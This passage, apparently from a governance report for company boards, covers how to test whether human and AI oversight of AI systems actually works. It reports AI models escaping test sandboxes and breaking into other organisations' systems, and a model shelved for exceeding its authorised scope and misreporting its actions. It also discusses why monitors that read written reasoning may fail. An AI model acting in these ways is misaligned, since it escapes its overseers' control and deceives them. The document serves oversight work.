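Directors should also assume that other people may read what they type into AI tools. In April 2026 the CLS Blue Sky Blog reported that a Delaware court had found that a chief executive's AI prompts may be subject to discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. A director who privately asks an AI tool whether the refund agent is breaking the law should therefore ask the board the same question.

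## How can a board tell whether oversight is working?

The retailer can miss every mistake the agent makes even if it puts a clerk's name on every large refund and discusses AI at every board meeting. Walker and Fallon Smith, a non-executive director and the founder of an AI firm, write in the accountants' magazine AB that some organisations document oversight that "looks credible on paper but fails completely in operation". Directors seldom watch the reviews take place, so they need evidence that would look different if nobody were reviewing the agent's work.

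### Five conditions

Oversight is meaningful when the overseer could find a mistake, could correct it, and would not suffer for doing so. That requires five things.

| Condition | A clerk who reviews the agent's proposals | The board |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Fifteen minutes for a large claim | An hour for a major proposal, with the papers a week ahead |
| Information | The customer's message and the order record, as well as the agent's summary | Figures from people outside the project |
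| Competence | Has recently settled such claims without the agent | Enough directors can recognise an evasive answer |
| Authority to say no | Can reject a proposal without asking a manager | Decides before the company signs the contract |
| No penalty for using it | Rejections do not count against a speed target | A director who objects keeps the seat |

One missing condition can make the other four useless. For example, a clerk who sees only the agent's summary can't discover that the agent misread the customer's message, even with plenty of time to review it.

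The penalty for rejecting a suggestion can be as small as some extra work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check suggestions from an AI system. Participants who had to correct the suggestions they flagged as wrong put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. If the retailer's software lets clerks approve a proposal with one click but requires a written reason for every rejection, they will probably let doubtful proposals through.

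For a board, authority is often the first condition to fail. Directors always have the legal right to refuse, but if the board paper arrives after the clerks who settle refunds have left, refusing would leave nobody to do that work. Penalties for asking questions are harder to see. Nobody dismisses a non-executive for asking about error rates, but the chair may describe that director as unconstructive and propose someone else next year.

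### Why reviewers stop finding mistakes

People tend to accept a machine's output even when they have evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid responded to 97% of the events that needed a response. Students with a usually reliable aid responded to only 59% of the events the aid missed, although both groups' gauges showed the same information.

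Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists classified 80% of the images correctly, and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to about 20% and 45%.

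Attention also fades quickly. Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% in the first half-hour and 26% in the second.

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched for tools in pictures of cluttered luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. At the retailer, each clerk reviews 32 large claims or suspected frauds a day. If one proposal in 200 is wrong, a clerk sees a mistake about once every six working days. If the agent improves to one in 1,000, the clerk sees a mistake about once every six weeks and is likely to miss a larger share of them.

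Similar problems appear with chatbots. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors who received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for those who received advice without them. The study was small, and models have improved since. But newer models may not make reviewers' work easier, because they make fewer mistakes and explain them more persuasively.

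Reviewers sometimes catch a machine's errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a US child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had miscalculated some of the risk scores shown to staff. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit. The refund clerks can make a similar check only if they open the order record.

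### When a reviewer makes a bad system look safe

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. Green's objections are that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask, and that by assuming they can, the policies lend legitimacy to systems that an agency might otherwise have had to justify or abandon. The supplier can point to the human reviewer, the agency can point to the supplier, and the reviewer takes the blame for errors that few people would have caught.

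Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency should show that using one is appropriate and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review both.

Green wrote about governments, but the argument also applies to companies that tell customers "a member of our team reviews every decision". Reviewers can still help, as the child-welfare hotline shows, and an organisation that dropped them might do worse. But when management says a risky system is safe because people review its decisions, the board should ask how many errors the reviewers catch. If nobody has measured this, the board should judge the system as if it had no reviewers.

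### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, software checked whether a patient's diagnosis was on a list of those that justified the test or treatment. The news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that when the diagnosis was not on the list, company doctors signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit."

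In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal spreadsheets that ProPublica reviewed. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in those two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

By this account, the doctors were competent and had formal authority, but they lacked time and information. The spreadsheets were monthly scorecards of how fast each doctor cleared cases, so a doctor who stopped to read a file would have looked slow.

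Appeals were a weak check too. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. One patient who did, a doctor, had claimed $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the rejection, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

Cigna Healthcare (2023) said in July 2023 that media reports had misrepresented a process for speeding up payments. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* defends the process, called PxDx, in more detail. Cigna says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and pays 94% of the claims automatically. It says that the process denies nobody care because it applies only after treatment, and that a doctor's office can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna also says that its medical directors review the mismatched claims and have no incentive to reject them, that the savings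 go to its clients, and that the software only matches codes and uses no algorithms or AI.

Whether the software counts as AI has little bearing on whether anybody reviewed its output. The 94% figure doesn't settle that question either, because the dispute is about the other 6%. Cigna's better argument is that matching codes is simple enough to need little review. If so, an insurer should say that software makes the decision rather than promise patients a doctor's judgment.

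Cigna's health plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. That promise is central to a lawsuit that patients filed in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the lawsuit proceed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge held that Cigna could not read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could not even oversee the algorithm. He had to accept the patients' allegations as true at that stage, so he did not rule on whether Cigna had done what they alleged.

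Cigna won on other points. It produced evidence that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six patients, so those three lost their right to sue over the process. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm. Another patient left the case in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The remaining two want to represent a larger class of patients, and both sides proposed 29 October 2026 as the deadline for making the case for this. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the trial date is 30 November 2027 and a similar case is under way in Connecticut.

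If a company records how quickly its reviewers work, as Cigna was already doing every month for its doctors, a director can ask to see those records. Waiting for a court to decide whether the reviewers are doing their job may take years.

### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles cover information, competence and authority well, but they do not specify how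 much time reviewers need or protect those who often reject the system's output.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an EU regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The refund agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, but a retailer that uses AI to choose among job applicants has until December 2027 to prepare.

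EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that the bank decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. So the rule can still apply when an employee makes the final decision, if that employee nearly always follows the score.

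The UK loosened its version of the rule on 5 February 2026, when new provisions replaced it and made fully automated decisions easier to use, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Companies must instead provide safeguards by telling people about the decision and letting them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* explains that the provisions apply if a system makes a significant decision about a person with no meaningful human involvement.

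The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on these terms, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, in March 2026. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO counts a person's involvement if they can influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment software and found that they often relied on it without effective human oversight.

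Under the UK test, a clerk who reads the file before closing an account for suspected fraud is meaningfully involved, while one who clicks through 50 closures in ten seconds almost certainly is not. Some clerks fall between these cases because they read every file but still agree with the agent nearly every time. The retailer needs measurements to find out whether these clerks are contributing anything.

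### An override rate near zero

The override rate is the share of a system's outputs that reviewers change or reject. Suppose the retailer's clerks override 0.5% of the agent's 640 proposals a day, or about three. The board could be looking at either of these situations:

| | Excellent system | Absent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that are wrong | 0.5%, or about 3 a day | 5%, or 32 a day |
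| Share of wrong proposals the clerks catch | All | 10% |
| Override rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Mistakes that get through | None | About 29 a day |

If clerks override only proposals that are wrong, the override rate is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the clerks catch. A board can't work out both from the override rate alone. Setting a target for overrides would not help either, since clerks could meet it by rejecting good proposals.

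A seeded-error test measures the share of mistakes that clerks catch. Someone outside the department mixes proposals containing known mistakes with the real ones, and the retailer counts how many the clerks reject. Boeing tested its inspectors similarly by hiding objects in aircraft. If the retailer plants 60 errors in a month and the clerks catch 42, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 80%. Inattentive reviewers would have caught far fewer. If the clerks do as well on real mistakes, an override rate of 0.5% means that the agent is wrong about 0.7% of the time and that between one and two mistakes a day get through.

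The breakdown may be more useful than the total:

| Planted error | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a claim that is clearly invented | 20 | 19 |
| Pays the wrong amount | 20 | 17 |
| Refuses a valid claim | 20 | 6 |

These clerks are good at protecting the company's money but not its customers. With only 20 errors of each kind in the test, the true catch rate for wrong refusals could be anywhere from 15% to 52%, rather than the 30% measured, but even 52% is poor. Clerks may approve wrong refusals because refusing looks cautious and so seems safe. The retailer could have clerks decide these claims before they see the agent's proposal, then repeat the test.

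Several details decide whether the result means anything:

- The planted errors should be rare. Sixty among a month's 12,800 proposals is about one in 213. If a fifth of the cases were planted, clerks would be more alert than usual and catch more.
- Clerks should know that the company runs such tests, but not which cases are planted.
- The customers should be invented, and the payment system should block the planted claims, so that a missed error costs nobody anything.
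- The result should not affect any clerk's pay, or clerks will learn to recognise planted cases instead of wrong ones.

### What the planted errors miss

A seeded test covers only mistakes somebody thought of, so the retailer should also audit cases the clerks approved. Each month, a separate team could pick 300 of them at random and decide them again without seeing what the agent proposed or what the clerk did. At 15 minutes each, this would take one person about two weeks.

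Suppose the team finds six errors, or 2%. At that rate, the clerks would have missed about 255 errors over the month and caught 64. They would be catching about 20% of real errors, compared with 70% in the seeded test. An estimate based on six errors is uncertain, but even if the true rate were 0.9%, the bottom of the 95% interval, the clerks would be catching only about 35%. The most likely explanation is that the planted errors were too easy to spot, so the next test should copy the mistakes the audit found.

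Time per case is easier to collect, since most software records it already. The board should see how the times are spread as well as the average. If a claim file has 300 words and a fast reader needs a minute for it, any approval within ten seconds came from someone who had not read the file. An average of several minutes can hide many such approvals. Long times are weaker evidence of reading, because a clerk can leave a case open while doing something else.

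Stop drills test whether staff have the authority to stop the agent and can use it without being penalised. Once or twice a year, the retailer could give the person on duty a realistic warning, without notice, and see whether that person stops the agent or rings a manager first. Directors should also ask what happened to the last person who stopped it unnecessarily. Suppose a needless one-hour stop costs £2,000, while a fault that makes 20% of decisions wrong costs £20,000 an hour. If confirming the fault takes an hour, staff should stop the agent whenever they see more than about a 10% chance of one, and most of their stops may then be false alarms. If a company has never had a false alarm, its staff are probably waiting until they are certain.

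### What AI monitors add

People can look closely at only a few hundred of the agent's 40,000 daily decisions, but a second AI system can read all of them and flag the suspicious ones. Suppose the agent gets 200 decisions a day wrong, and the monitor flags 90% of these along with 1% of the correct ones. Of its 578 flags, 180 (31%) would be real mistakes. If each flag takes two minutes to check, two or three people could check them all. By comparison, a random sample of 200 decisions would contain one mistake on average.

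People may also be better at checking flagged cases than at checking all the agent's decisions. Wolfe and colleagues' subjects missed the most when the targets they were looking for were rare, and errors are much more common in the flagged cases, where nearly a third contain one, than in all the agent's decisions, where one in 200 does.

Monitors can be accurate when they are told what to look for. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments rejected nearly every cheat. But a monitor built on the same model as the refund agent may make the same mistakes. If an update makes the agent misread "the parcel never came", the monitor may misread it too and flag nothing. The retailer should use a different model for the monitor, plant errors among the cases it reads, and have people check some of the cases it passed.

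Monitors that read what a model writes may also become less useful as models improve, because more of the models' thinking may happen outside their written reasoning (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. A retailer that licenses its agent usually can't inspect that activity, but it can compare what the agent did with the order records, a check that doesn't depend on the agent's account of its reasons.

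People still have to act on the flags. Walker and Fallon Smith advise boards to ask what happens when there are more cases than people can handle, and they do not accept "continuous monitoring" as oversight unless specific triggers make a person step in. If a fault made 20% of the agent's decisions wrong, this monitor would raise about 7,500 flags a day, enough work for 31 people. The retailer should set a number of flags, perhaps 1,500, at which staff stop the agent instead of letting the queue grow.

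### Signs that the board's own oversight is real

A board can also check how often it overrides management. If management has brought 40 AI proposals over several years and the directors have approved every one unchanged, either the proposals were excellent or nobody examined them. If a careful board would change one proposal in ten, the chance that it would approve 40 in a row unchanged is about 1.5%. Management may have dropped its weaker ideas because it expected hard questions, which would be to the board's credit, but management should then be able to name the ideas it dropped.

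Four events are good evidence that a board's oversight has an effect, though management or the directors can stage each of them.

| Sign | How someone could stage it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The board changed or refused a proposal | Management adds an extravagant item for directors to strike out | Compare the first draft with what the company did a year later |
| The company breached a limit and acted on it | The board sets a trivial limit, or the response is another training course | See whether the required response came on time and whether the error rate fell |
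| The company stopped a system | It retires one that it was about to replace | Find out whether the system still had users, a budget and a defender |
| Bad news reached the board before the press | Executives tell directors once a journalist has asked for comment | Compare the date staff first knew with the date the board heard |

A real refusal usually leaves somebody worse off. If the retailer's board delays the agent's rollout by three months because the trial was too small, the company loses £1.25 million in savings and an executive may miss a bonus. The proposal may also go ahead in parts, each too small to need the board's approval, so the company secretary should keep a list of what the directors refused and report any part that goes ahead.

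A board can easily misread the number of breaches. A company may have recorded none in three years because its systems are excellent, its limits are loose, or nobody is keeping count. Even when many breaches are recorded, the board may note each one and do nothing. Boeing's directors heard about the stamping failures for years, and management was always working on a fix.

Directors can test whether serious AI incidents are reported to them. Once a year, internal auditors could collect the 20 most serious incidents from staff logs, customer complaints and the supplier's notices, then check how many should have reached the board under its own rules, how many did, and how long each one took. If 12 should have reached the board and only seven did, the directors should review the other five and find out who decided not to report them.

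## What is different for boards of companies that build the most capable AI?

The retailer buys its refund agent from a supplier, which builds it on a model from a frontier developer. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their directors have much the same legal duties as the retailer's, but their mistakes can hurt people who never bought the product. Nobody fully knows what a new model can do until the company has trained and tested it, and the model can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it.

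### Harm the company does not pay for

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion would earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model three months early, but the early release might let someone cause a disaster that costs the public $3 trillion. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so the disaster would cost them at most $1 trillion, even if every victim sued and won. The early release is therefore worthwhile for them if the chance of disaster is below one in 500. If the full harm is counted, the chance must be below one in 1,500, though users' gains from having the model sooner would raise that threshold somewhat. If the chance is one in 1,000, directors who consider only shareholders could easily approve a release whose expected harm exceeds its benefits.

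The most capable AI could harm the public far more than its developer could ever pay for. The developer's board therefore can't set its risk appetite the way the retailer's board did, by staying well below what the company could afford to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this requirement.

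### Training, internal use and release

An AI developer has to spend heavily on training a model before it can find out most of what the model can do, whereas a retailer can test a finished product before committing to it. Tests also show only what the testers managed to get the model to do. Even if testers try 3,000 times to get help with a dangerous task and always fail, up to one attempt in 1,000 might still succeed. With a million such requests after release, that could mean 1,000 successes, and users may have better tools than the testers did.

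An AI model can cause harm while it is still being tested. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the model behind a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). A board that considers a model only when it is ready for sale would be too late to prevent such incidents.

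| Decision | What directors might ask for first | What the company can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Train a more capable model | A forecast of its abilities, and security that would stop a thief from copying it | It can delete the model, unless someone has stolen it |
| Use the model internally | Tests of whether it stays within its permissions, and limits on its access to code and the internet | It can withdraw the model, but may have to recheck all the work the model did |
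| Sell access to the model | Tests for dangerous abilities, with outsiders trying to get past the safeguards | It can switch the model off, but some harm may already have happened |
| Publish the model for anyone to download | The same tests with the safeguards removed, since users can remove them | Nothing, because other people keep their copies |

### Capability thresholds as a risk appetite

Frontier developers set out the risks they will accept in documents usually called safety frameworks. A typical framework contains capability thresholds, each of which describes an ability, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company must have in place once a model has it. Each threshold works like one of the retailer's risk limits, and together the thresholds make up much of the developer's risk appetite, the risk it chooses to take.

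The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for models that could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to such harm easier, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open up new routes to such harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards even during development.

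These thresholds are less precise than a 0.5% error rate. Experts have to judge whether a model's help would make a real difference to a novice, and someone then has to judge whether the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. So it matters who makes these judgments. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, executives decide, and the board can reverse the decision. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether to release a model and told the board before going ahead. The board had to approve changes to the policy. Under Google DeepMind's framework, internal councils review the company's response plans.

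Executives at all three companies have much of the authority in practice, because they commission the tests and interpret the results. A board could reasonably leave ordinary releases to them but require its own approval for the first release above a threshold, any exception to the framework, and any change that raises a threshold or weakens the safeguards it requires. Executives could make the rules stricter without board approval.

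Competition can also loosen these limits. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say publicly that it is relaxing them and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A clause like this could let the least careful developer influence how much risk the others accept, so the board should decide for itself whether the conditions are met.

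### What the EU and California require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the binding AI Act. One chapter deals with systemic risk, which means large-scale harm from the most capable models. It divides responsibility into four parts:

- Oversight: a board committee, for example, supervises how the company assesses and reduces the risks.
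- Ownership: senior executives, such as the head of research, manage them.
- Support and monitoring: someone who does not run the core business, such as a chief risk officer, helps the owners and checks on them.
- Assurance: internal auditors or outsiders tell the board whether the process works.

Developers that sign the code must also decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and may develop, use or release a model only if its risks stay within that level. This is close to what the Financial Stability Board asks of banks, except that no outside body sets a minimum for developers. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

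California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more of the governance to the company. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using one extensively within the company, and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow these processes. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law does not require the board to approve the framework or changes to it.

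SB 53 gives directors a new source of information. Companies must give employees who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to raise concerns. They must also share those concerns and their responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone accused in the report. The fines are small, at no more than $1 million per violation. The developer in the example above would gain 2,000 times as much by releasing its model early.

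### The White House Accord

President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. The text, quoted at length in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

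1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
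4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this. It receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The fourth layer addresses a real weakness, since directors would no longer rely on the chief executive alone for safety information. But the accord sets no capability thresholds and does not expressly give the committee power to stop a training run or a release. The committee could therefore receive excellent reports on a model's controls even if the company should not have trained the model.

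The accord originally had no deadlines. Trump set up a task force to follow up on it, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). In October it started a 120-day clock on its work and told developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

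In December the companies agreed to the following dates, listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| By | Each company will |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

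The auditor may therefore start a month before the company has minimum standards to audit against, and the audit has no deadline. The board committee's meeting comes last, and it is the only item that the companies merely "aim" to achieve. It would be better for the committee to meet first and choose the auditor itself. Otherwise, the executives who run the controls may also choose the people who assess those controls.

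All of this remains voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) says companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. Deutscher notes that the signatories already followed several of the practices. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks.

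Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both called the accord a start, and its text allows for later laws. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it more as an achievement in itself. The accord's dates are a modest improvement, since anyone can ask each company in February whether its committee has met. A useful answer would also include what the committee changed.

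### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

OpenAI's directors used a board's greatest power, dismissing the chief executive, but could not sustain the decision. On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, but gave few details. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and all but one of the directors who had removed him left the board. A law firm's review later found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

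The board had full formal authority and no conflicting financial interest, but it could not run the company without the staff. It might have done better by explaining its reasons and preparing a successor whom employees would accept. Even so, employees who expect to become rich from their shares have a strong reason to side with a chief executive who is raising the company's value.

OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman sat on it at first, but it became independent of management that September, under Zico Kolter, a computer science professor. Its powers became clearer when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The committee belongs to a non-profit foundation, which appoints and can remove the operating company's directors. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release,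 even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds. On safety and security, the operating company's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits.

On paper, this goes well beyond the accord. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the operating company's board, and the committee still depends on management for much of its information.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

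In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch the following month. On 28 September it confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within the scope its users had authorised, and the other tested whether it reported its actions truthfully.

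OpenAI made the decision itself. Jain explained it publicly, but it is unclear whether executives decided alone or the Safety and Security Committee took part. The case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a release for safety, but weaker evidence that its board can make it do so. The failed tests also concerned the model's behavior, not its capabilities, so a framework with only capability thresholds would not have stopped the release.

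In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide. The next developer might make the opposite choice with the same test results, and nobody outside the company could overrule it.

Basu cites a New York Times report, published the day after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, that the company's executives had dismissed staff's safety concerns some months before its models broke into other organisations' systems. Directors who hear about safety only from executives might never learn of such warnings. A committee could ask each quarter for every written objection to a training run, test or release, including those that executives rejected, and speak to some of the people who wrote them.

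### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic tries to protect its mission by limiting investors' power. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it also gave its seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, through a single share held through a company they own. That control ends if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

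Investors therefore can't outvote the founders, whether they want faster or slower releases. The trustees are the main check. They can choose directors willing to refuse a release, but that process is slow, and the company may decide on a release within weeks. The trustees also need information from sources besides the founders.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on. He may be right, since a pause by one careful company could leave the lead to less careful ones. But competitors were always likely to carry on, and a limit that a company removes when it becomes a competitive disadvantage gives the public little protection.

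On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the dropped commitments. They counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, ranging from safety researchers to supporters of faster AI development.

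Anthropic thinks the rules should bind every developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei opposes a general pause but calls for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Such laws would solve the problem of competitors carrying on, but none exists yet. Until one does, Anthropic's directors have to decide what the company will refuse to do even if a rival does it. A written answer would be more reassuring than the existence of the trust.

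### Founders at Meta, Google and SpaceX

Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns xAI. These founders can in practice replace the directors, including the members of the independent committee the accord calls for. The committee can still ask hard questions, and a director who resigned in protest would attract attention. But if Zuckerberg or Musk, who are also chief executives, insisted on releasing a model, the committee could delay the release only as long as he tolerated it.

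A founder with secure control is also freer to be cautious, because shareholders can't dismiss him for giving up revenue. So founder control makes safety depend heavily on one person's judgment, which could be better or worse than the shareholders'.

### Assessors inside the company

Two developers have let outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

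These assessors could help directors more than another committee would. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a board gains real authority when it becomes better informed. Someone who can read internal test results and talk to researchers may notice what a summary leaves out. If outsiders with this access had seen the warnings at OpenAI, they might have taken them to the board.

The assessors can't stop a release, though, and they work there because the company invited them. A developer that dislikes their findings could narrow their access next year. The board committee could make that harder by requiring that assessors send their findings to it and to executives at the same time, that nobody reduce the assessors' access without its approval, and that the company publish the reason whenever it ends an agreement early.

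### When AI does the research

Frontier developers increasingly delegate the work of building the next AI model to AI, whereas the retailer delegates refunds. Anthropic estimates, based on ratings by its models, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March.

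This delegation can grow gradually, without anyone asking the board to approve it. It also weakens the separation between managing a decision and controlling it. If one model writes the training code for its successor, designs the safety tests and summarises the results, the same flaw could affect all three. People or an unrelated model should carry out at least some of the tests.

As AI agents do more work, people can check a smaller share of it. Suppose agents run 5,000 experiments a week and researchers have time to examine 200. If one experiment in 1,000 weakens a safeguard, there will be five such experiments a week, and random checks would find about one every five weeks. If only 100 experiments can affect safeguards, the researchers could examine all of them and still have time for 100 others. The board should approve the rule that people check all work that can affect safeguards,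 but it does not need to choose the experiments itself.

It could approve a short schedule for research, like the retailer's schedule for refunds:

| Research decision | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Run a small experiment in an isolated environment | Agents, within a weekly limit on computing power |
| Change what a model is rewarded for in training | A named researcher, who records the reason |
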